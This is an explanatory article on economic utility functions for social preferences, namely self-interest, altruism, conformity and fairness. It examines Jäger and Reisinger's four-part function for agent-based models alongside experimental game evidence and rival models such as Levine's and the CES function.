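# Modelling human social preferences with a universal utility function: self-interest, conformity, altruism and fairness

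## Payoffs, utility and the games that test them

Social preferences are preferences about what happens to other people as well as to oneself. Since the early 1980s economists have studied them mainly through simple games played for real money. In these games people give cash to strangers, turn down offers that would leave them richer and pay into common funds from which they could profit without paying. A person who cared only about their own earnings would do none of this. One response is to keep the economist's usual tool, the utility function, and include other people's earnings in it. Jäger and Reisinger (2021), in *Can We Replicate Real Human Behaviour Using Artificial Neural Networks?*, proposed one such function for use in any simulation, with four personal values: self-interest, altruism, conformity and fairness. To judge such a function, readers need some idea of what a utility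 function is and what behaviour it has to fit.

### Payoff and utility

A payoff is what a person receives from an outcome, usually money or points, not counting how they feel about it. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes for a particular person, who chooses the available outcome with the highest number.

Suppose Ann must choose between two ways of dividing money with Ben. Division A gives Ann £7 and Ben £1. Division B gives each of them £6. If Ann is selfish, her utility is her own payoff, so A scores 7, B scores 6 and she picks A. If Ann is generous, and a pound for Ben counts half as much to her as a pound for herself, A scores 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 7.5 and B scores 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9, so she picks B. Her generosity changes the utilities but not the payoffs. She picks B whenever a pound for Ben counts more than one fifth as much to her as a pound for herself, because moving from A to B costs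 her £1 and brings him £5.

A function represents a person's preferences if it gives outcome X a number at least as high as outcome Y's exactly when the person likes X at least as much as Y. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists if the person can compare any two of them and, whenever they like X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, they also like X at least as much as Z.

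A worked example from *Social preferences*, part of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, shows how much the shape of the utility function matters. Zoë, a student, wins £200 in a lottery and can share it with her flatmate Yvonne. A selfish Zoë keeps everything, while the altruistic Zoë in the example keeps £140 and gives £60. A fixed weight on Yvonne's money would not lead to that split, because Zoë would keep every pound if the weight were below one and give every pound away if it were above one. Her willingness to give has to shrink as Yvonne gets richer relative to her. When both have £120, for instance, she would give up only £4 to bring Yvonne another £10. The formula 0.7 ln(x) + 0.3 ln(y), where x is Zoë's money, y is Yvonne's and ln is the natural logarithm, fits both choices. Economists call the shape of such a formula its functional form, as distinct from its parameters, which here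 are 0.7 and 0.3.

A utility function is a compact description of a pattern of choice, and it can be accurate whether habit or sympathy lies behind the pattern. Zoë need not calculate logarithms for hers to describe her choices. The formula x^0.7 × y^0.3 gives different numbers from the logarithmic one but puts every division of the money in the same order, so it represents her preferences equally well, and her choices could not reveal which of the two she was "really" using. (Where chance is involved, the sizes of the differences also matter, so fewer formulas are interchangeable.) Jeffrey Carpenter is similarly cautious in *Social preferences*, an entry for a dictionary of economics, writing that people "behave as if they value the outcomes accruing to other reference agents".

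Carpenter also explains why economists long resisted including terms for other people's payoffs in utility functions. If researchers can add terms freely, they can account for any behaviour by assuming that the person preferred it, so the theory explains nothing. A utility function is therefore informative only if researchers fix its terms in advance and then check whether the same parameter values fit choices in several different situations.

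Most of the utility functions that economists have proposed are outcome-based, meaning that utility depends only on the payoff each person receives. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, judge that these functions explain the basic results of the three games below well, but are less successful at explaining experiments in which changing the wording or adding an option changes what people choose.

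### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

The dictator game has the simplest rules. The experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum of money, and the dictator decides how much to pass to an anonymous recipient, who has no say. A selfish dictator passes nothing, but many real dictators pass something. Gifts cluster at zero and half of the total, as Capraro and colleagues report, so the average gift describes rather few dictators.

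In the ultimatum game, the recipient gains a veto. A proposer offers a responder a share of the money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. Economists derive the selfish prediction by working backwards from the end of the game. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount because it is better than nothing, and a selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible.

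People depart from this prediction in both roles. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Offers varied a good deal between studies, averaging 26% in a group in Peru and 51% in a group in Japan. According to Carpenter, responders routinely reject offers below a fifth of the total.

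People still show a taste for fairness when the sums are large. Oosterbeek and colleagues expressed the stakes as a share of national income per head and found that the offered share was less than six percentage points lower at the largest stake in their data than at the smallest. Larger stakes make responders more willing to accept, but Carpenter notes that some still refuse offers when the sum equals three months' spending.

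Responders' choices are better evidence of social preferences than proposers' choices. A responder who refuses £2 out of £10 gives up £2 for certain, which no selfish person would do. A proposer who offers £5 may care about fairness or may only want to avoid rejection. If a selfish proposer expects a £2 offer to succeed half the time and a £5 offer to succeed always, the low offer earns £8 × 0.5 = £4 on average and the even split earns £5, so the proposer would choose the even split out of self-interest.

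Experimenters used the dictator game to separate these motives, because the recipient cannot refuse the dictator's offer. Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues (2021), in *Social preferences across different populations*, compared 96 observations of the ultimatum game with 144 of the dictator game, all run under standard rules. In a conference draft of that paper, the average offer is 41.5% in the ultimatum game and 25.3% in the dictator game. The difference of about 16 points is a rough estimate of how much proposers offer to avoid refusal, while the quarter of the money that dictators give is hard to explain as strategy.

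That division of motives does not hold everywhere, however. The same draft contains estimates of how offers vary with a country's economic development. At the top of the development scale, predicted offers are 38.3% in the ultimatum game and 20.6% in the dictator game. At the bottom, they are 42.5% and 36.5%, too close to distinguish statistically. Parameter values estimated from students in rich countries may therefore be a poor guide to people elsewhere.

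### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of n players receives an endowment e and chooses a contribution c to a common fund, keeping the rest. The experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it equally among all players, whatever they put in. Capraro and colleagues write the payoff of player i as

payoff of i = e − cᵢ + α × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here α is the marginal return, the amount each player gets back from each unit contributed to the fund. If the experimenter doubles the fund and four people share it, α is 2/4 = 0.5. The game poses a dilemma when α lies between 1/n and 1.

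A player who contributes one more unit loses 1 and gets back α, a net change of α − 1, which is negative. This change does not depend on what the others contribute, so a player always earns most by giving nothing. The group also loses 1, but each of its n members gets back α, a net change of nα − 1, which is positive. The group's total payoff is therefore ne + (nα − 1) × total contributions, which is lowest when everybody gives nothing.

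The payoffs below are for a game with four players, an endowment of 20 and a marginal return of 0.4, in which each player gives everything or nothing.

| Players who give all 20 | Payoff of each giver | Payoff of each non-giver | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who stops giving always gains 12, but the other three lose 8 each, so the group loses 12 overall. If all four players act in their own interest, each ends with 20 instead of the 32 they could have had.

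In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West collected data from 237 such games with 17,940 participants. Players first contributed 49% of their endowment on average, and contributions then fell by about 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, a group would still contribute roughly a quarter of its endowment in the tenth round.

A selfish player who understood the game would contribute nothing at any marginal return α below 1, so changes in α within that range would make no difference. But in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, a meta-analysis of 27 studies, Zelmer (2003) found that groups contribute more when the marginal return is higher. They also contribute more when members can talk to each other, and experienced players contribute less. The effect of the marginal return is as we would expect if people place some weight on others'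 payoffs, since a higher α lets them give others the same benefit while giving up less money.

Burton-Chellew and West instead argue that many players give at first because they misunderstand the game, and stop as they learn what pays. To test this, they had people put virtual money into a "black box" without telling them that other players existed or how the box worked out their returns. Concern for others could play no part, yet contributions started at similar levels. In groups of three with a marginal return of 0.4, they fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. Where the group was larger or the return higher, a player's own choice had less influence on what came back, and contributions ended at just over 50%. In the published games, contributions also declined faster in smaller groups and at lower returns.

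Another ten games had a marginal return above 1, so contributing everything was best for both the individual and the group. Selfish and altruistic players alike should therefore have given 100%, but players began at 66% on average. Some of them must have been confused or wanted to hold the others back.

First-round contributions in public goods games probably overstate how much people care about each other. The size of the overstatement is disputed, with estimates of the proportion of confused players ranging from 4–10% in some studies to around half in others. Burton-Chellew and West go further and conclude that people in general are not altruistically motivated to help others. Giving in the dictator game is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because players don't need to learn that giving money away leaves them with less. Still, a researcher who fits a utility function only to public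 goods data could mistake players' errors for kindness.

### Measuring inequality in a group

With two players, a single subtraction gives the inequality between them. A larger group needs a summary, and the usual one is the Gini coefficient. It adds up the absolute differences between all ordered pairs of people, counting each pair once in each direction, and divides the sum by twice the squared group size times the average payoff:

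G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × average payoff)

Take the row of the table in which three players give and one does not, with payoffs of 44, 24, 24 and 24 and an average of 29. Three pairs differ by 20, and each counts twice:

Sum of differences = 3 × 2 × 20 = 120  
G = 120 / (2 × 4² × 29) = 120 / 928 ≈ 0.13

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all payoffs are equal. When one person has everything, it is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 in a group of four and close to 1 in a large group. Because the formula divides by the average payoff, the same gap produces a higher coefficient in a poorer group. If only one player gives, the gap between giver and non-giver is still 20, but the coefficient rises to 0.16.

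Used in a utility function, the coefficient doesn't capture whether a player is ahead or behind, or how much the players have, and both plainly matter to people. It is the same for the player with 44 as for the players with 24. It is 0 both when everyone gives and each player has 32, and when nobody gives and each has 20, so a person who cared only about equality would be indifferent between those two outcomes.

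A utility function that counts only the amounts people receive fails in the ultimatum game. A responder who refuses £2 out of £10 leaves both players with nothing, whereas accepting would have given the proposer £8 and the responder £2. Any function that rises with both players' payoffs ranks acceptance higher, however much or little weight it gives to the proposer's, so neither selfishness nor generosity can explain the refusal. An outcome-based function can fit it only if it also includes some comparison between the two payoffs, such as a dislike of having less than the other person.

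Dictators' gifts are more ambiguous. Someone who splits £10 evenly may value the recipient's £5 for its own sake, as Zoë values Yvonne's money, or may dislike being ahead. Anyone who wants one formula for all these situations has to decide which facts about other people's payoffs to include: the amounts themselves, the gap between a person's payoff and each of the others, the distance from the group's average, the spread across the whole group, or some combination.

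## The four-part utility function, term by term

Jäger and Reisinger came to this choice from computer simulation, not from experimental economics. They build agent-based models, in which each person, car or household is a separate "agent" and larger patterns, such as traffic jams, emerge from what the agents do. The modeller must decide who the agents are, what environment they live in, what they can sense, what their goal is and what rules they follow. In *Replacing Rules by Neural Networks* (2019), Jäger called the first four decisions relatively straightforward and the search for valid rules one of the biggest challenges in the field. The rules often rest on assumptions from psychology or economics that are hard to back up.

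Nobody can write down rules that pick a good move in every chess position, but the goal can be stated in one line, as a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Jäger therefore had the modeller write a utility function and used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find which actions raise it. In a model of segregated neighbourhoods, an agent gained a point for each neighbour from its own group and lost a point for each neighbour from the other group. *Using Neural Networks for a Universal Framework for Agent-based Models* (Jäger, 2021) extended the method to Sugarscape, a well-known simulation of agents that gather a resource. Jäger presented the need for a utility function as a trade-off, since a function is usually much easier to define than a set of rules.

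Modellers still had to write a new function for every system, since a score that counts neighbours is no use in a model of tax evasion. *Can We Replicate Real Human Behaviour Using Artificial Neural Networks?*, published in a modelling journal in February 2022, proposed a single function intended for nearly any agent-based model, which would remove that step as well.

### Three requirements and a grid

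Jäger and Reisinger set three requirements for the function:

- It should use only quantities that exist in most systems.
- It should include properties that can differ from one individual to another.
- It should describe more than the behaviour of a purely self-interested person, by including values such as fairness and altruism.

The first requirement is the strictest. Agents in different models have little in common except that they can act and have a goal. Their possible actions depend on the system, so a function that applies to every model can only use the goal. Modellers usually express success in reaching a goal as a payoff, which is why Jäger and Reisinger had to build their function from payoffs.

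An agent can consider its own payoff or somebody else's, in either absolute or relative terms. Jäger and Reisinger matched each of the four resulting quantities with a personal value.

| | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Self | My payoff: **self-interest** | My payoff ÷ payoff of others: **conformity** |
| Others | Payoff of others: **altruism** | Uniformity of payoffs: **fairness** |

The grid lists payoff information. Only its labels are psychological, and some of them fit loosely. Conformity usually means behaving as other people do, but here it means having a similar payoff. Fairness is in the row for others, although its measure covers the whole group, including the agent. The grid also doesn't specify what an agent wants from each quantity. A person who compares their payoff with other people's might want the ratio to be as high as possible or close to one.

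A shared utility function that fits into any model could save modellers from inventing terms, but they would still have to test whether the terms suit their case. *Using Machine Learning for Agent Specifications in Agent-Based Models and Simulations* (2023), a review of how modellers use learning algorithms, lists seven purposes a simulation can have, including prediction, explanation and illustration. Anyone who reuses a model for a different purpose has to build and check it again. Jäger and Reisinger write that it is not clear whether their formulation is the best choice for all systems.

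### The equations

The function uses two payoffs, both expressed as shares of the largest payoff possible in the system, and four personal values, each between 0 and 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p_s | The agent's own payoff ÷ the maximum possible payoff |
| p_o | The average payoff of the other agents ÷ the maximum possible payoff |
| si | Self-interest: the level of p_s that the agent wants |
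| al | Altruism: the level of p_o that the agent wants |
| co | Conformity: how close the agent wants p_s and p_o to be, as a ratio |
| fa | Fairness: the weight on equality as against the agent's own payoff |
| G | The Gini coefficient of all payoffs, including the agent's own |
| λ | A multiplier for unmet targets, set to 10 |

Three of the terms are costs. The self-interest cost is

C_si = max(0, si − p_s)

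The expression max(0, …) means "whichever is larger, zero or the number that follows". An agent with si = 0.5 wants at least half of the maximum payoff. If it gets 0.4 of the maximum, the cost is 0.1, and if it gets 0.5 or more, the cost is zero. The altruism cost has the same form, with the average payoff of the others in place of the agent's own:

C_al = max(0, al − p_o)

For conformity, Jäger and Reisinger first divide the smaller of the two payoffs by the larger:

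prop = min(p_s, p_o) / max(p_s, p_o)

C_co = max(0, co − prop)

The proportion is 1 when the agent's payoff equals the others' average, and falls towards 0 as the two move apart in either direction. With co = 0.8, an agent incurs no conformity penalty if the others average 20 points and its own payoff is between 16 and 25.

The last term is a reward:

rew = fa × (1 − G) + (1 − fa) × p_s

The parameter fa sets how much weight an agent gives to equality relative to its own payoff, from 0 (only its payoff matters) to 1 (only equality matters). At fa = 0.5 the two have equal weight, so the agent values a fall of 0.1 in the Gini coefficient as much as a gain of a tenth of the maximum payoff. At fa = 0.8 it values the same fall as much as a gain of four tenths of the maximum payoff.

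The complete function is

U = −λ × (C_si + C_al + C_co) + rew, with λ = 10

As long as nobody's payoff is negative, each cost and the reward lie between 0 and 1. The costs are multiplied by 10, so the reward can decide between two outcomes only when their total costs are equal or nearly so. If one outcome's total cost before multiplication is more than 0.1 lower than another's, it always has the higher utility, because their rewards can differ by at most 1.

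### A worked example

Suppose Dana and three other people will receive 80 points in total, and nobody can get more than 40. Dana's self-interest, altruism and fairness are all 0.5, and her conformity is 0.8. In the first division, she gets 30 points and the others get 20, 20 and 10. In the second, everybody gets 20.

| | Dana 30, others 20, 20 and 10 | Everybody 20 |
|---|---|---|
| p_s | 0.75 | 0.50 |
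| p_o | 0.417 | 0.50 |
| Self-interest cost | 0 | 0 |
| Altruism cost | 0.5 − 0.417 = 0.083 | 0 |
| Proportion | 0.417 / 0.75 = 0.556 | 1 |
| Conformity cost | 0.8 − 0.556 = 0.244 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Reward | 0.781 | 0.75 |
| **Utility** | **−2.50** | **0.75** |

The unequal division has the higher reward, because Dana's extra ten points are worth slightly more to her than the equality lost. But it misses two targets, because the others average less than half of the maximum and Dana is too far ahead of them. Those shortfalls add up to 0.328, which becomes a penalty of 3.28, about three quarters of it from conformity. So Dana chooses the equal division by a wide margin.

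Modest changes in her altruism and conformity targets reverse that choice, even with the same payoffs and fairness parameter. If her altruism were 0.4 and her conformity 0.5, the unequal division would meet every target. Its utility would rise from −2.50 to 0.78, just above the equal division's 0.75, and Dana would take the 30 points.

A high fairness value does not guarantee an equal choice either. Suppose someone has the maximum fairness value (fa = 1), wants three quarters of the maximum payoff (si = 0.75) and has no other targets. The equal division falls short of the self-interest target by 0.25, so its utility is −2.5 + 1 = −1.5. The unequal division meets the target and has a utility of 0.81, so this person picks the division that gives them the most, even though the reward puts no weight on their own payoff.

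### Targets and weights

Self-interest, altruism and conformity are targets, while fairness is a weight that determines how much of one thing a person will give up for another. Most economic models of altruism also use a weight, adding other people's payoffs to the person's own after multiplying them by a personal weight. For example, *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) simulates an agent that plays the ultimatum game by choosing the demand with the highest utility. That demand depends on how much more important wealth is to the agent than fairness.

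The idea of a target comes from Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which proposed that people often simplify decisions by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Psychologists would call that boundary an aspiration level. Simon was responding to economic theory, which required people to assign a definite value to every possible outcome and rank them all. He saw no evidence that people do this in complicated situations.

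Simon himself raised the obvious objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. One of his replies was that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another was that a two-valued scale may be a good enough approximation if extra money matters less and less to the seller.

Jäger and Reisinger's function avoids the objection in a different way. Below the target, utility falls steadily as the shortfall grows. Above the target, a higher payoff still increases the reward unless fa = 1. The function therefore bends at the target rather than jumping. For an agent with fa = 0 and no altruism or conformity target, an extra point raises utility eleven times as much below the self-interest target as above it.

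Altruism has no such second term. Once the others' average reaches the agent's target, further gains to them add nothing to the agent's utility. A person who put a fixed weight on others' payoffs would keep valuing those gains however rich the others became. An experimenter could in principle distinguish the two accounts by varying how much the recipients already have. If the target account is right, generosity should stop near a particular level, and that level should differ between people.

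Using targets also limits how people can differ. Ann, in the earlier example, valued a pound for Ben at half a pound for herself. The four-part function cannot reproduce that exchange rate through its self-interest and altruism terms. Suppose Ann has si = al = 1, which she can never exceed, and co = fa = 0. Then

U = −10 × (1 − p_s) − 10 × (1 − p_o) + p_s = 11p_s + 10p_o − 20

and Ben's pound is worth ten elevenths of her own. If al is low enough for Ben to have reached it already, his pound is worth nothing. Changing the targets moves the points at which Ann starts and stops caring about a payoff, but the strength of her concern comes from λ, which is the same for everyone.

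Targets can also conflict, and the equations then determine which takes priority. Suppose Dana wants 30 points for herself and an average of 20 for the three others, with conformity and fairness at zero. That would take 90 points, but there are only 80. Each point she keeps closes her own gap by 1/40, while each point she gives away closes the gap in the others' average by only a third as much. Her best choice is therefore to keep 30 and leave the others with an average of 16.7. Anyone with these two targets would do the same, because no parameter lets a person put the altruism target first.

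### How large λ has to be

In Dana's original example, λ could be much smaller without changing her choice. The unequal division has a utility of 0.781 − 0.328λ, while the equal division meets every target, so its utility is 0.75 whatever the value of λ.

| λ | Dana 30, others 20, 20 and 10 | Everybody 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.095 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
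| 10 | −2.50 | 0.75 |

The ranking reverses only when λ falls below about 0.095, roughly a hundredth of the value Jäger and Reisinger chose. λ is only loosely "similar to a Lagrangian multiplier", as they describe it. Solving a problem with constraints gives each constraint its own Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best result would improve if that constraint were slightly looser. Jäger and Reisinger instead picked λ in advance and applied it to all three costs.

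The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* has a closer match, a penalty parameter. The technique replaces a strict constraint with a penalty for breaking it. In the chapter's simple example, we want the smallest number x that is at least 1. We can drop the constraint and minimise x + μ × max(0, 1 − x) instead. Each unit that x falls below 1 lowers the first term by 1 and raises the second by μ. The minimum is therefore at x = 1 if μ is above 1, but if μ is below 1, the total keeps decreasing as x falls and there is no minimum. More generally, under standard conditions, a solution to the constrained problem remains a (local) solution to the penalised one if the penalty parameter is larger than the largest Lagrange multiplier.

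This result matters because the function is meant to serve every system, and how large λ must be depends on the system. Suppose Dana's only target is that the others average 20 points out of 40, and otherwise she wants as much as possible for herself (al = 0.5 and her other values are 0). Everybody has 20 points, and she can take ten points in total from the others. Doing so would raise her own payoff by a quarter of the maximum, adding 0.25 to her reward.

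With three others, their average would fall by 3.3 points, or 0.083 of the maximum. The penalty is 0.83, so Dana does not take the ten points. With twenty others, the average would fall by half a point, or 0.0125 of the maximum. The penalty is 0.125, so she takes the ten points, even though her values and the others' total loss are the same as in the smaller group.

For transfers like this one, the altruism target holds only if λ is larger than the number of other people. A λ of 10 is enough for the small groups that play most laboratory games. Jäger's segregation model had 200 agents, so λ would have to exceed 199. A modeller could choose a much larger λ to be safe, but that would not change how the three costs trade off against one another, since λ multiplies all of them equally.

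### Preferences outside the function

In the grid, conformity was the agent's payoff divided by that of the others, which is above one when the agent is ahead and below one when the agent is behind. Jäger and Reisinger removed that distinction by always dividing the smaller payoff by the larger. If the others average 20 points, Dana loses the same utility through the conformity term whether she has 10 points or 40, because the ratio is 0.5 in both cases.

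Because the penalty depends on ratios, however, being behind hurts her more than being ahead by the same number of points. When the average is 20, being ten points behind gives her a penalty of 3, and being ten points ahead gives her a penalty of 1.3. The formula makes this asymmetry the same for everyone, whereas models of inequity aversion have separate parameters for envy and guilt.

No term increases with a lead over other people. The function therefore cannot describe someone who wants to have more than others, or a spiteful person who wants to push those below them further down. It can describe someone who wants people richer than them brought down to the same level. Suppose Dana, with her original values, has 20 points and each of the others has 40. Her utility is −2.30, compared with 0.75 when everybody has 20, so she would prefer that the others lose 60 points in total, even though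 she gains nothing.

Someone who wanted the group to earn as much as possible would make the opposite choice, but no setting of the function describes that person in groups of more than two. The nearest is si = al = 1 with conformity and fairness at zero, which gives 11p_s + 10p_o − 20. In a group of four, p_o is the average of the other three people's payoffs, so it would need three times the weight of p_s for utility to follow the group's total.

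In the function that Jäger and Reisinger tested, an agent treats all others alike, through their average. They suggest, but did not test, weighting each person by the strength of their link to the agent in a social network, so that close relatives would count for more than acquaintances. A negative link could then describe rivalry.

The function also has a gap when everybody gets nothing, because the conformity proportion and the Gini coefficient both become 0 divided by 0. This outcome is common in experiments and occurs whenever a responder in the ultimatum game refuses an offer. The modeller has to add a convention, and the prediction can depend on it. Take a responder with co = 0.8 and no other values, who is offered £2 out of £10. Accepting gives a proportion of 0.25 and a utility of −5.3. If two payoffs of zero count as equal, refusing gives a proportion of 1 and a utility of 0, so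 the responder refuses, as many people do. If the software instead returns 0 for any division by zero, refusing gives a utility of −8 and the same responder accepts.

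## Self-interest and altruism: payoffs in absolute terms

Most economic models of altruism use weights, whereas Jäger and Reisinger use targets. The weight-based models differ mainly in whether a person trades their own payoff for other people's at a fixed rate.

### Adding payoffs together

The simplest function adds a fixed fraction of everybody else's payoff to one's own:

utility = own payoff + w × total payoff of the others

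*Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) traces this approach to the economist John Ledyard in 1994. A person with a positive weight w is altruistic, one with w = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative w is spiteful. For example, someone with w = −0.3 would pay up to 30p to make another person lose £1.

In a public goods game with n players and a marginal return α, a player who contributes one unit loses 1 − α and gives each other player α. The linear sum therefore predicts that a player contributes when w, the weight on others' payoffs, is above (1 − α) / ((n − 1)α). With a marginal return of 0.4, this threshold is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.17 in a group of ten. It predicts that players contribute everything if their weight is above the threshold and nothing if it is below. The linear sum also predicts all-or-nothing giving in the dictator game, so a fixed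 weight cannot produce Zoë's gift of £60 out of £200.

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the weight that people put on their own and others' outcomes. In a common test, the Slider Measure, people choose a position on each of six lines. One line runs from 100 points for oneself and 50 for a stranger to 50 for oneself and 100 for the stranger. Researchers average the payoffs chosen for each person, subtract 50 from both averages and express the result as an angle. The tangent of the angle is an estimate of w. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019), for example, convert an angle of 22.8° into a weight of 0.42.

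Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, gave the slider test to 1,009 American online workers and invited them back over four years. The average angle was 23.9°, which corresponds to a weight of 0.44. Few people were competitive, meaning that they gave up points to get further ahead of the stranger. People's ranks in the first and last waves correlated at 0.58, and scores on the test were more stable than gifts in the dictator game. Concern for strangers therefore seems to be a fairly lasting trait, although *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (2024) reports only moderate agreement between the slider test and another widely used test.

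The conversion from angle to weight is rough, because a person with a constant weight would always choose one end of a line. Across the six lines, any positive weight up to about 0.41 gives an angle of 7.8°, and any weight from 0.43 to 1 gives 37.1°. Frei and colleagues found clusters close to these values, near 10° and 35°. But a person who wants equal payoffs scores 37.5°, so the upper cluster could contain both people who want a large total and people who want equality.

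### Caring about other people's utility

Ann might care about how happy Ben is, not how much money he has. If Ben also cares about Ann's happiness, her utility depends on his, which depends on hers. In *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, Jamison (2011) deals with this loop by having each person revise their utility in rounds, in response to the other's latest level, until both utilities stop changing.

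Suppose Ann's utility is her payoff plus a times Ben's utility, and Ben's is his payoff plus b times Ann's. If the rounds settle, they reach

Ann's utility = (Ann's payoff + a × Ben's payoff) / (1 − ab)

The denominator is the same for every outcome, so Ann ranks outcomes just as she would with a weight of a on Ben's payoff. With two people, this theory therefore predicts the same choices as the linear sum.

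If the two people care too much about each other, their utilities don't converge. In Jamison's example, both payoffs are 1 and both weights are 2, so each person's utility rises from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit. The two equations do have a solution, with both utilities equal to −1, but Jamison rejects it as unreasonable.

The theory is more informative when it involves three people. If Ann puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben's utility and Ben puts 0.5 on Carl's, Ann puts 0.25 on Carl's payoff even if she has no direct concern for him. An experimenter could test this by checking whether Ann becomes more generous to Carl when she learns that Ben likes him.

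### Why altruists accept low offers

The linear sum with a positive weight w on the other player's payoff cannot explain why responders refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, and neither can any other function that rises with both players' payoffs. Accepting £2 out of £10 gives a utility of 2 + 8w, while refusing gives 0, so more altruism makes accepting more attractive. Replacing payoffs with utilities does not help, because Ann's ranking stays the same. In Jäger and Reisinger's model, the self-interest and altruism terms never fall when a payoff rises, so refusals must come from conformity or fairness.

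The linear sum can explain refusals if the weight w is negative, but only by assuming a lot of spite. A responder refuses an offer of s out of £10 when w is below −s / (10 − s).

| Offer out of £10 | Responder refuses if w is below |
|---|---|
| £1 | −0.11 |
| £2 | −0.25 |
| £3 | −0.43 |
| £4 | −0.67 |
| £5 | −1 |

Spite on this scale conflicts with how proposers behave. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, examined 130 final-round offers from ultimatum games in four countries, with the sums converted to $10, and grouped the proposers' demands into three levels.

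| Proposer demands about | Share of proposers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 28% | 100% |
| $6 | 52% | 82% |
| $7 or more | 20% | 65% |

Levine assumed that proposers and responders come from the same population of three types. The most altruistic type demands $5, the middle type $6 and the most spiteful type $7. To match the acceptance rates, some of the middle type must accept a $7 demand and others must refuse it, so this type must be indifferent between accepting and refusing, which requires w = −3/7.

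But a proposer with that weight would not demand $6. Levine rounded the acceptance rate for $6 to 80%, so the demand is worth 0.8 × (6 − 3/7 × 4) = $3.43 to such a proposer. A $7 demand, with a 65% acceptance rate, is worth 0.65 × (7 − 3/7 × 3) = $3.71. People spiteful enough to refuse as responders would therefore demand more as proposers than most of Levine's proposers did.

### Concern that depends on the other person's kindness

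Levine's solution was to let the weight depend on both people. Each person has a coefficient a between −1 and 1, and person i puts this weight on person j's payoff:

weight = (aᵢ + λaⱼ) / (1 + λ)

Here λ measures how much the other person's character matters. It is unrelated to the penalty multiplier in the four-part function. With λ = 0, the formula reduces to the linear sum. Levine settled on λ = 0.45 and coefficients of −0.9 for the spiteful 20%, −0.22 for the middle 52% and 0.29 for the altruistic 28%.

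Players cannot see each other's coefficients, but they can infer them from behaviour, so a responder who mildly dislikes people in general can strongly dislike someone who makes a greedy demand. A responder who faces a $7 demand concludes that the proposer is spiteful. A responder of the middle type then gives the proposer's payoff a weight of (−0.22 − 0.45 × 0.9) / 1.45 = −0.43, which makes the responder indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If the demand is $6, the same responder infers that the proposer is also of the middle type, so the weight is only −0.22 and the responder accepts.

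Levine set the altruists' coefficient using data from the centipede game, not the ultimatum game. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a growing pot or pass. A player who passes at the last move gives up $1.60 and raises the other player's payoff by $5.60, and 18% of players did so. If altruists are indifferent between taking and passing there, the weight they put on the other player's payoff is 1.60 / 5.60 = 0.29.

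With every parameter now fixed, Levine turned to a public goods experiment. His parameters imply that only altruists contribute, and only when the marginal return is high.

| Marginal return | Group size | Predicted contributions | Actual contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 28% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 28% | 24% |

The match is impressive for a model fitted to other games, but only the averages match. Most contributors gave part of their money, while the model predicts that each person gives all or nothing. Contributors also played repeatedly with the same people, so some may have given because they hoped to get something back.

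The dictator game is a more serious problem for Levine. Because no weight in his model reaches 1, it predicts that nobody would give up a dollar to give a stranger a dollar. Many dictators do, and Jamison also notes that the model cannot account for such gifts. Levine's population has negative coefficients for 72% of people, and a person of the middle type would pay about 22 cents to destroy a random stranger's dollar. This is hard to reconcile with Frei and colleagues' study, which found few competitive people.

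Levine's function also depends on more than payoffs. A responder's utility from the same split of $7 and $3 depends on how kind they think the proposer is. A modeller therefore has to specify what agents believe about each other as well as what they earn.

### Varying the price of giving

Partial gifts are easier to explain if a person's willingness to give changes with how much each side already has. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used a function with this property, known as the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. With x for one's own payoff and y for the other person's, it is

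U = (a × x^ρ + (1 − a) × y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The share parameter a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of the person's own payoff. The curvature parameter ρ, at most 1, sets how readily they accept a loss for one side in return for a gain for the other.

Suppose a person with a = 0.5 compares a division of 9 and 3 with a division of 5 and 5.

| Curvature | Utility of 9 and 3 | Utility of 5 and 5 | What the person cares about |
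|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 6 | 5 | The total |
| ρ close to 0 | 5.2 | 5 | The product of the two payoffs |
| ρ = −1 | 4.5 | 5 | Mostly the smaller payoff |
| ρ → −∞ | 3 | 5 | Only the worst-off person |

When a = 0.7 and ρ is close to 0, the formula is approximately Zoë's x^0.7 × y^0.3. When ρ = 1, it is a linear sum in which the other person's payoff has a weight of (1 − a) / a relative to one's own.

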